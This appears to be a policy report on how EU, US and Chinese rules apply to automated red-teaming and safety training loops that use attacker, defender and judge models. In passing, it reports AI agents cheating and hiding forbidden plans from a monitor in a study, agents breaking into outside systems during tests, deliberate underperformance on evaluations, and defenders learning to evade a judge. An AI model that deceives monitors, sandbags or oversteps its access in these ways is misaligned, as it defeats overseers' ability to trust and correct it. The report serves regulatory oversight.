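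External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how varied their test environments are and how those environments differ from real use. For GPT-Red, OpenAI would have to explain the limits of its threat model, which excludes, for example, attackers who plant text in several places.

The appendix also requires reproducibility, which the code defines as consistent evaluation results from the same data, code and conditions. This requirement covers the tests, so an outsider must be able to validate the success rate, but the developer doesn't have to make the training repeatable. The developer can show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office enough of the test data, code and settings. OpenAI could therefore comply without releasing GPT-Red to the public, if it gave the Office what it needed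 to check the results.

#### Strong enough attacks

Under Appendix 3.2, testers have to bring out the full range of a model's capabilities and tendencies. They must minimise the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them, for example by performing badly on purpose. At a minimum, they have to match the skill of the people who might misuse it and give it the tools it would have in ordinary use.

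An attacker model can fall short of this even if it produces millions of attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacker, for example, used five tactics almost exclusively. GPT-Red had little training on multi-message attacks, so a low success rate in its jailbreak tests would be weak evidence that a patient human attacker would fail. The developer has to compare its attacker with likely adversaries, and reporting an attack success rate doesn't do that.

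Appendix 3.3 requires tests that show whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a release decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. Automated red teaming is well suited to testing how well safeguards work now, because it can repeat a large set of attacks on every checkpoint. Predicting whether they will withstand future attack methods requires separate evidence and judgement.

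#### Qualified teams

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A test for biological weapons, for example, needs someone who understands biology. The code gives a PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as examples of evidence that someone is qualified. Teams also need enough staff, computing power and engineering support. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

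The code seems to let qualified people use agents as tools, as long as those people remain in charge of the evaluation. The listed qualifications are only indicative, and a model could conceivably meet one of them by having developed a published evaluation method. But the code refers to staff and working days, so its drafters seem unlikely to have accepted a team of agents. However fast the agents worked, people would still need enough time under the code to design the tests, fix errors and analyse the results.

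### External evaluators and their access

As well as its own tests, a signatory needs evaluations by qualified external evaluators (Appendix 3.5). They must have expertise in the particular risk, sound information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The code defines an independent external evaluator as "a natural or legal person" with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A model is not a natural or legal person, so it cannot be the evaluator. An outside company could use its own attacker model in an evaluation, but if the developer bought that model and ran it in-house, the evaluation would not be external.

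A developer may go without external evaluators if it searches for them early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A developer is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. There must also be no reason to think the reference model's own risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no change that would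 materially increase the risk.

This exemption could matter a great deal for safety training loops. A checkpoint that had received only some extra training against attacks would often have the same capabilities as its predecessor, so its developer could argue that no new external evaluation was necessary. That argument would be reasonable for a small fix but weaker after many rounds, because small changes can add up to a different model.

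#### What outsiders get to see

The code gives external evaluators different access before and after release. The European Commission has wider powers, set out in its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since August 10, 2026.

| Who evaluates | Access to the model and related material |
|---|---|
| External evaluators in the full assessment | Enough access for the evaluation. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its reasoning, a version with few safeguards, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
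| External evaluators after release | Free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| The Commission or experts it appoints | Whatever the evaluation requires, which can include source code, weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to change its state during a test |

Access after release can be online, at the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies, and the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies here too. None of these entries explicitly includes the attacker model. But the saved attacks that trained GPT-5.6 are training data, and the held-out ones are a test set. If they were relevant to a systemic risk, an external evaluator would have a good argument for seeing them, and might then be able to replay them without the release of GPT-Red.

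Measure 3.5 also bars signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of these evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. In a closed loop, a developer would want to train on an outside tester's successful attack, and a system that automatically collected attacks from everyday use might pick it up by accident. The developer would need to label evaluators' traffic and exclude it from training, which keeps outside tests useful as held-out tests.

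A drawback of this rule is that the developer can't, without permission, use the evaluator's own examples to train away a dangerous weakness. It may still use the findings to assess and reduce systemic risk, for instance by having staff write new examples of the same weakness. It is less clear whether it may have an attacker model generate thousands of close variants of one protected attack, which would comply with a narrow reading of the rule but defeat much of its purpose.

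Evaluators who find a problem can usually publish it. The developer may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed conditions.

### What the AI Office learns from the Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The report can contain far more than a public system card, so gaps in OpenAI's or Anthropic's publications don't prove that either company has broken the code.

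#### The use of models to train or test other models

Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the model has been and will be used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report on Claude Opus 4.8, or at least an updated version of it, should therefore cover the model's work as researcher and monitor in Anthropic's August study. The report on GPT-5.6 should cover GPT-Red because it must also describe the model's training method, its data and all its safety measures. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so an up-to-date report on GPT-5.5 might have to mention GPT-Red too.

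Under Measure 7.3, developers must also outline how they plan to improve the model over the following six months, including any work that other AI models will do. The AI Office could therefore learn about a planned loop before the loop produces a new release. But the outline only needs to be high-level and might not reveal which steps are automated.

Measure 7.2 also requires the company to justify in detail why it accepts the risks, including the safety margin, and to explain how it reached its decision. The margin must allow for possible test errors and for ways around the safeguards. The company needs measurable or other suitable criteria for each systemic risk, but the code doesn't explicitly require a maximum attack success rate for release.

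#### How much five samples reveal

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must provide all results that help explain the systemic risks, describe how it scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. In a safety training loop, a sample could be one episode, from the attacker's prompt to the defender's final action.

Suppose that the judge has made a mistake in 1% of the episodes. The chance that five random episodes include at least one of these mistakes is

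1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. To have a 95% chance of including one, the AI Office would need n episodes, where

1 − 0.99^n ≥ 0.95

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299. At ten minutes per episode, one person could read them in about 50 hours, which is feasible for an important evaluation but not for every test of every checkpoint. The reader also has to recognise the mistake, and someone who noticed only half of the flawed episodes would need to read 598.

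More frequent flaws are easier to find, but five samples are still very few. In the August study, Anthropic confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, and five random transcripts would have included at least one of these about 12% of the time. If a test had a 0.05% attack success rate, the Office would see a successful attack in only about one of every 400 five-episode samples.

The code partly makes up for this. The developer has to add any episode that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for more, and the developer must then supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples. Five samples can show the Office what a test looks like and help it decide what to ask next, but they can't confirm a low error rate. The Office has good reason to ask for a larger sample from a closed loop, because perhaps nobody has read the individual episodes.

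#### The limits of the training

Developers must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. One example in the code is that training on undesirable behaviour may make future instances of it harder to identify. This is a serious problem for safety training loops, because a defender trained against a judge may stop only the behaviour the judge detects and continue with behaviour it misses. The attack success rate would fall whether the defender had become safer or its undesirable behaviour had only become harder to detect.

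Programs can collect some of the evidence, such as results from a judge that wasn't used in training. But an account of a loop's limits has to include what its designers left out of the threat model, and nothing in the loop would have led its models to explore those gaps. People who know the threat model need to write this part, or at least check it.

#### When a retrained model needs a new report

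Signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If they intend to release a model with such a change, they must first finish the updated report and the full assessment behind it (Measure 7.6). For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

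A loop may produce a new checkpoint within days, before a team can complete a 20-day evaluation. The developer only has to wait if the change is material. Training against one new class of attack, as in the Atlas update, would not normally weaken the case for releasing a model. But improving a model in one respect can have side effects, such as the lower instruction-following scores in Anthropic's study.

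The code sets no numerical threshold for a material change. A developer could sensibly run lighter-touch evaluations on every checkpoint, write down in advance which changes trigger a full assessment, and have a person decide borderline cases. The developer should also compare each checkpoint with the last one that was fully assessed, because comparing it only with the previous checkpoint could hide a gradual decline. Separate EU rules on product liability may also apply to the release of a retrained model.

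### Named responsibilities and ten-year records

Measure 8.1 requires a company to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level. A large company is presumed to comply if it divides responsibility as follows. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management. Executives who run areas such as research or products manage the risks from those areas. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and can't also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the system works.

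A model can't fill any of these positions. Claude Opus 4.8 could approve training code, but an executive would remain responsible for relying on that approval. The code of practice also separates roles only for people. Under the standard arrangement, the chief risk officer can't be the head of research, but no similar rule stops a developer from using the same model as researcher and monitor. A company could therefore have an independent risk officer who depends on a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it monitors.

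The code doesn't require companies to publish the names of the people responsible for a model's risks. If OpenAI has followed the standard arrangement, the AI Office should be able to find out who they were for GPT-5.6, even though the public can't.

The code's security rules count hostile operations by AI models as insider threats. The safeguards they list include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, and checks for tampering with training data. When a model writes the attacks or the training examples, the data to check includes that model's output.

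Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its place in larger AI systems, and their own evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk management. The ten-year rule appears before this second requirement, and it isn't clear whether the rule applies to both, so a careful company would keep records of those decisions for ten years too.

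Even then, the record might not be a complete audit trail. The code requires detailed descriptions and results, but it doesn't explicitly require the developer to save every attack, reply and verdict. In the example with 20,000 attacks, a developer might keep the method and the totals and delete the rest. If someone then discovered a flaw in the judge in year five, an outsider could not replay the evaluation. The reproducibility rule is a reason to save the outputs, but the code doesn't specify how long that rule applies. Storage is cheap compared with training, so developers have little practical reason to delete them.

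### The AI Office's powers and their use in 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If they aren't enough, the Commission can demand information or access to a model, and can order a developer to reduce the model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

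When the Commission tests a model, the implementing regulation of August 2026 lets it make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer then can't collect the Commission's attacks and train on them. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it also considers any contracts between that expert and AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

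The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had found them insufficient.

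These cases may determine how far the rules apply to a developer's internal research and testing. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings, but its spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

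A broad exemption would leave a closed loop largely unregulated while it ran, but it would protect the developer less once the resulting model was on the market. The developer would then need to have evaluated the model and documented its training, even if all the work had taken place in a research department. The AI Office would find it much harder to regulate a loop that trained only an experimental model.

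The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few staff for detailed checks, the Office will have to choose which evaluations get hundreds of samples and depend on outside evaluators for much of the rest.

The Office is therefore working out which evaluators to trust. In July 2026 it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from the European Commission, gives the Office's current views, which may change. In November the Office announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes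 the question of whether these evaluators should see internal models and training data and receive advance notice of new training methods. An evaluator with that access could watch a loop like GPT-Red from the inside, but such access is only a proposal for now.

### Which duties a closed loop can meet

These verdicts assume that the loop deals with a systemic risk and that the developer has signed the code. They are interpretations, since the AI Office had not decided its first cases by early December 2026. "Automation alone" means models and programs can do the work after people have set it up.

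| Duty | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing (Article 55) | Automation alone for the attacks | The wording does not require human attackers |
| Lighter-touch evaluations (Measure 1.2) | Automation alone | The code names automated evaluations as an example |
| Open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Unclear | A judge may miss behaviour that nobody told it to look for |
| Rigorous tests of the model and its safeguards (Appendix 3.1 to 3.3) | Added human work | Someone has to check the judge, the realism of the tests and the strength of the attacker |
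| Qualified teams (Appendix 3.4) | Added human work | The requirements on expertise and staffing assume people |
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Outside work, unless an exemption applies | A model is not an independent person or organisation |
| Access for external evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Outside work, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | Independent people have to do the testing |
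| No training on evaluators' tests without permission (Measure 3.5) | Automation alone for exact copies; unclear for close variants | A program can exclude labelled tests, but the rule does not mention variants |
| Disclosure of a model's role in developing or testing others (Measure 7.1) | Added human work | Programs can list the uses, but the company has to approve the report |
| Five random samples (Measure 7.3) | Automation alone | A program can draw them, and more if the AI Office asks |
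| Limits of safety measures (Measure 7.3) | Added human work | The loop cannot be relied on to find gaps in its own design |
| New assessment before a materially changed model ships (Measure 7.6) | Added human and usually outside work; unclear when it applies | The code does not define how large a change has to be |
| Named responsibilities (Measure 8.1) | Added human work | Executives and oversight bodies hold these responsibilities |
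| Ten-year retention (Measure 10.1) | Automation alone for storage; added human work for the reasons behind decisions | A program can save files, but people have to explain why they made a choice |

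## Disclosure rules in the United States and prescribed checks in China

The EU code sets detailed standards for testing but leaves most of the numbers to developers. California and New York require less, as the largest developers must publish how they assess and manage extreme risks but can choose their own tests. China's national standard for generative AI is much more specific. It sets a minimum number of test questions, a pass rate and the number of answers that people must check by hand. None of these rules specifies who or what must write the attacks.

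### Who has to comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and therefore training a model against attacks. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are well above that threshold. The law does not cover the university team that trained Self-RedTeam's small models.

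New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

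### What developers must publish about testing

Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and reviews those assessments before release. The wording of the two requirements differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks as identical. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That gives New York's regulator somewhat better grounds for objecting to a vague document.

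When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by disclosing that. DWT's summary of the California law, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), adds "(if any)" after mentioning evaluators.

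California dropped a requirement for yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, from an earlier version of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the 2030 date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement from its bill.

Neither law mentions red teaming. A developer therefore doesn't have to disclose whether a model wrote the attacks, how many there were, what instructions the attacker received or how often people disagreed with the judge. It could leave all of this out of its summary and still truthfully report that it tested its safeguards and found them adequate.

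The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A prompt injection that makes an agent empty one user's bank account falls far below this threshold. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to its GPT-5.6 system card 25 days after first publishing the card. SB 53 would have required a summary by the time of release if those results had been part of a catastrophic risk assessment, but it probably required no disclosure for ordinary prompt injection.

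A retrained checkpoint needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. The developer's framework has to explain how it decides this, so each developer largely sets its own threshold. An update like the one for Atlas would probably not meet it.

### Incidents, internal models and penalties

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York will allow 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Both states require the developer to warn the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

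Most incidents count only if they have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In Anthropic's August study, some agents tried to disguise forbidden plans from the monitor, although the research was not designed to make them do so. But their deception would be hard to describe as a catastrophic risk, because they were trying to raise a small model's benchmark score. Similar deception by an agent training a frontier model would be a much stronger candidate for a report.

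The laws also cover attacker models that never leave the company. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. But if GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built GPT-Red from, exceeded the computing threshold, GPT-Red is a frontier model. In that case, OpenAI's framework has to address the catastrophic risks of using GPT-Red internally, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries.

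In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the EU's AI Act, by comparison, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, but California's law lets employees who manage safety risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, as the office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

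A developer's most important duty could be to follow its own framework. If a company promises that people will read 500 of the judge's verdicts before each release, skipping that step is a violation. The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published a low attack success rate while knowing that the judge was unreliable could break this rule, but one that made a reasonable mistake in good faith would not.

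Neither law requires a developer to save the attacks and verdicts. The only retention rule applies when a company redacts a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, and requires the company to keep the unredacted version for five years. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that names three contacts, who must be reachable but need not be the people who approved the model.

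### Federal definitions and guidance

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It described dedicated red teams as the usual way to do this work, so the definition did not exclude automated attackers. The order also required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to give the government their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 later used the same threshold, but it did not include the definition or require developers to hand over those results.

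NIST addressed automation more directly in its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, a voluntary guide published in July 2024. It lists four ways to staff a red team: members of the public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with AI. NIST said that AI-led red teaming can cost less than using people alone, and that people may be better at finding some kinds of harm and AI at finding others. It also advised organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before using them in decisions. A closed loop that sends a success rate straight to the release team would fit poorly with that advice.

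NIST's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since worked on automated evaluation. In January 2025, under its earlier name, it reported an experiment on hijacking AI agents through prompt injection. The strongest attack in an existing test succeeded 11% of the time, but the best new attack that red teamers developed for the particular model succeeded 81% of the time. A year later, CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but the hijacking experiment shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate the risk from an attacker that adapts.

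None of this guidance is binding, but a developer that adopted it in a framework under SB 53 would have to follow it.

### Attempts to override the state laws

An executive order of December 11, 2025, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. Congress has clearer authority to override them, and SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

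Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, the leading laboratories would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

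Federal preemption of state AI laws was still an open question in early December 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate argued over it on a panel. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to outlast the Democrats' midterm victory but sees a chance of a federal standard.

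A federal override wouldn't necessarily weaken the rules for safety training loops. The House draft would have restored the outside audits that both states gave up. The effect would depend largely on whether auditors could see the attacks and verdicts or only check that the company had published the right documents.

### China's standard and the document it grew out of

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), has been in force since November 1, 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It can therefore apply to a service whose model is far too small to fall under SB 53. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

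The developer has to test for 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or promotes terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include commercial violations, harm to other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The two documents contain almost the same numbers but differ in who or what does the checking.

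| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000 |
| Answers checked by people | At least 1,000 questions, 90% must pass | The same |
| Answers checked by programs or models | At least 1,000 with keywords and another 1,000 with a classifier, 90% must pass each time | At least 1,000 with technical means such as keywords and classifiers, 90% must pass |
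| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, with at least 95% refused | The same, but people do the checking |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, with at most 5% refused | The same, but people do the checking |
| Labels for safety training | A reviewer approves every item | The same, with an explicit reference to manual review |
| Signatures on an in-house assessment | At least three responsible people | No such rule |

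An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870. The developer must update the bank at least once a month.

The loss of the signature requirement matters for accountability. TC260-003 required signatures from the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles. The 2025 text doesn't repeat this requirement, although the authorities that register AI services may still ask for signatures.

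It's also uncertain how strictly China applies the standard. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates. But the standard supports the official process for registering AI services, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting approval. The 90% minimum and the review of every safety label appear in the main text, while the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

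#### How the standard treats a safety training loop

The standard recommends something close to a safety training loop, in which developers build a bank of questions that cause the model to produce risky answers, use the bank to improve the model, and then test the model again. Nothing prevents another model from writing those questions, and a developer could also use an attacker model to write the 2,000 questions for the official test.

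No rule requires these two question banks to be separate, so the official test may include questions used in training. Monthly updates reduce the problem but don't remove it, because new questions from the same attacker may closely resemble the old ones.

The rule on safety labels could affect a closed loop much more. The standard defines annotation as adding information such as tags to data, "manually or automatically", and requires at least one reviewer to approve every item of safety annotation. In *MART*, a model's scores determined which answers the defender trained on. These scores look like automatic annotation, so a person would have to approve each one the developer used.

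It is less clear whether the rule covers reinforcement learning, in which the judge's verdict becomes a reward and the developer may never assemble a labelled dataset. The standard links safety annotation to fine-tuning and mentions reinforcement learning separately, which supports reading the rule as excluding reinforcement learning. If the rule does cover it, a person would have to review every verdict that trained the defender, and self-play on the scale of GPT-Red would be impractical.

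### The same loop under both systems

In the earlier example, 600 of the 10,000 attacks in the second round succeeded, but the judge counted only 150. Suppose the developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply and also offers the model as a chatbot in China. It draws its 2,000 official test questions at random from the second round of attacks and uses the loop's judge for the technical check.

When people check 1,000 answers, they find about 60 unsafe ones, a pass rate of 94%. The judge finds about 15 in its own sample of 1,000, a pass rate of 98.5%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so anyone who compared the two figures would see that the judge was missing most of the successful attacks. But the model passes because the standard only requires both figures to reach 90%, and no rule requires the developer to explain the gap.

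In California, the developer wouldn't have to make the manual check. If the attacks concerned a catastrophic risk, it would publish a summary of its assessment and results, which might include the misleading 1.5% figure. That statement would be lawful as long as the developer reasonably believed the figure.

| What an outsider might want to know | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model wrote the attacks | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose |
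| Whether the judge was accurate | Only if the developer chooses to report it | The two pass rates can show it, if someone compares them |
| How often the model refuses harmless requests | No duty to disclose | People test at least 300 questions |
| Whether outsiders tested the model | The extent of their involvement in assessing catastrophic risk | No requirement for outside testing |
| How the company manages catastrophic risk | A public framework and summaries of assessments | Only indirectly, through general risk types such as threats to national security |
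| Who can see the results | The public, except for redactions and confidential reports | No duty to publish them |

The check on harmless requests would provide a figure that OpenAI didn't publish for GPT-5.6. Under the Chinese standard, a model that refused 16 of 300 harmless questions would fail. But the sample must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so the result would partly measure how the model handles politically sensitive subjects.

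The Chinese test is poorly suited to agents. Its pass rates apply to the content a model generates, while the danger of a prompt injection usually comes from what an agent does. For example, OpenAI's attacker had the Atlas agent send a resignation letter that would probably pass as ordinary text. The standard requires developers to monitor inputs for injection attacks but sets no success rate for them.

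Both systems could also miss an attacker that has come to rely on a few tactics. China's 31 risk types ensure that the questions cover a range of subjects, but they don't require a range of tactics. A question bank would meet the requirements even if the attacker put every question inside a detailed story, as one attacker in the Self-RedTeam experiments nearly always did. In the United States, the public might never learn which tactics the developer had tried.

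### Whether a rule should fix the amount of human checking

A fixed minimum of human checking is valuable because this checking is the easiest part of a training loop to cut. It costs money and delays releases, and the judge model has already given its verdicts. Under SB 53, a company that checks no answers by hand can comply as easily as one that checks thousands. With a minimum, an inspector can count the records, and competitors can't gain time by skipping the work. People are also less likely to repeat the judge's mistakes than a similar model would be.

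Checking the Chinese sample also costs very little compared with developing a model. People have to check 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions, which takes about 53 hours at two minutes each.

The main objection to a fixed number is that it can be too small for one purpose and excessive for another. With 1,000 answers, the manual check enforces the 90% minimum quite well. A service with a true rate of 8% unsafe answers would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 12% would fail about 97% of the time. But the minimum is low enough that a service can give 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which would be alarming if those answers helped people build weapons.

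A model can also have a high overall pass rate while failing every question on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on a particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail every question on three such risks and still score about 92.5% if it answered everything else safely. A pass rate for each risk would prevent this, but it would require larger samples for the rarer risks.

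Fixed rules also become outdated. Both Chinese documents specify a bank of 2,000 questions, which attacker models can now write very quickly. To keep its own thresholds current, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. New York's new office will be able to add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law. It could, for example, require developers to disclose how many of the judge's verdicts people had checked and how often they disagreed with the judge.

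A tired reviewer can approve 1,000 answers without reading them carefully, and the record will look the same as one from a careful review. China's standard addresses this by requiring annotators to be trained and tested, and by having different people label and review the data. But a well-trained general reviewer may not recognise a dangerous instruction in biology. The EU code's requirement for qualified evaluation teams addresses that problem better than a required headcount or sample size does.

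Reviewing every safety label is much harder to justify than checking a fixed sample, because the work grows with the number of examples the loop generates. In Anthropic's experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the best solution used about 2,400 training examples, which one person could review in 80 hours at two minutes each. At the same rate, the half a million questions that Perez and his colleagues generated would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A developer that had to review every label might train on fewer attacks and end up with a less robust model.

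A better rule would specify how accurately the developer must know the judge's error rate, which would then determine the sample size. People could read a random sample of the attacks that the judge marked as failures. If they read 300 and find none that succeeded, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the attacks marked as failures were successes. For weapons-related attacks, a regulator could demand a limit of 0.1%, which would require reading about 3,000. The developer could still automate the attacks and most of the judging, but it would have to publish how many verdicts people had read and the errors they had found.

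## Public commitments to red teaming and the role of outside people

Before the laws in California, New York or the EU took effect, leading AI companies had promised to red-team their models. Seven of them accepted White House commitments in 2023, and sixteen signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The G7 countries also wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. All three texts call for testing by outsiders as well as by a company's own staff, but none specifies whether a person or a model should write the attacks. A company with a good safety training loop might therefore argue that it fulfills these promises by running the loop. Whether that is true depends on the exact wording of the promises and on what people outside the company contribute.

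### What the three texts require

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas such as misuse, societal risks and national security. The companies promise a detailed testing regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for every major release of a model beyond the industry's frontier. They also agree to publish their red-teaming procedures and the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether the model was fit for release. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

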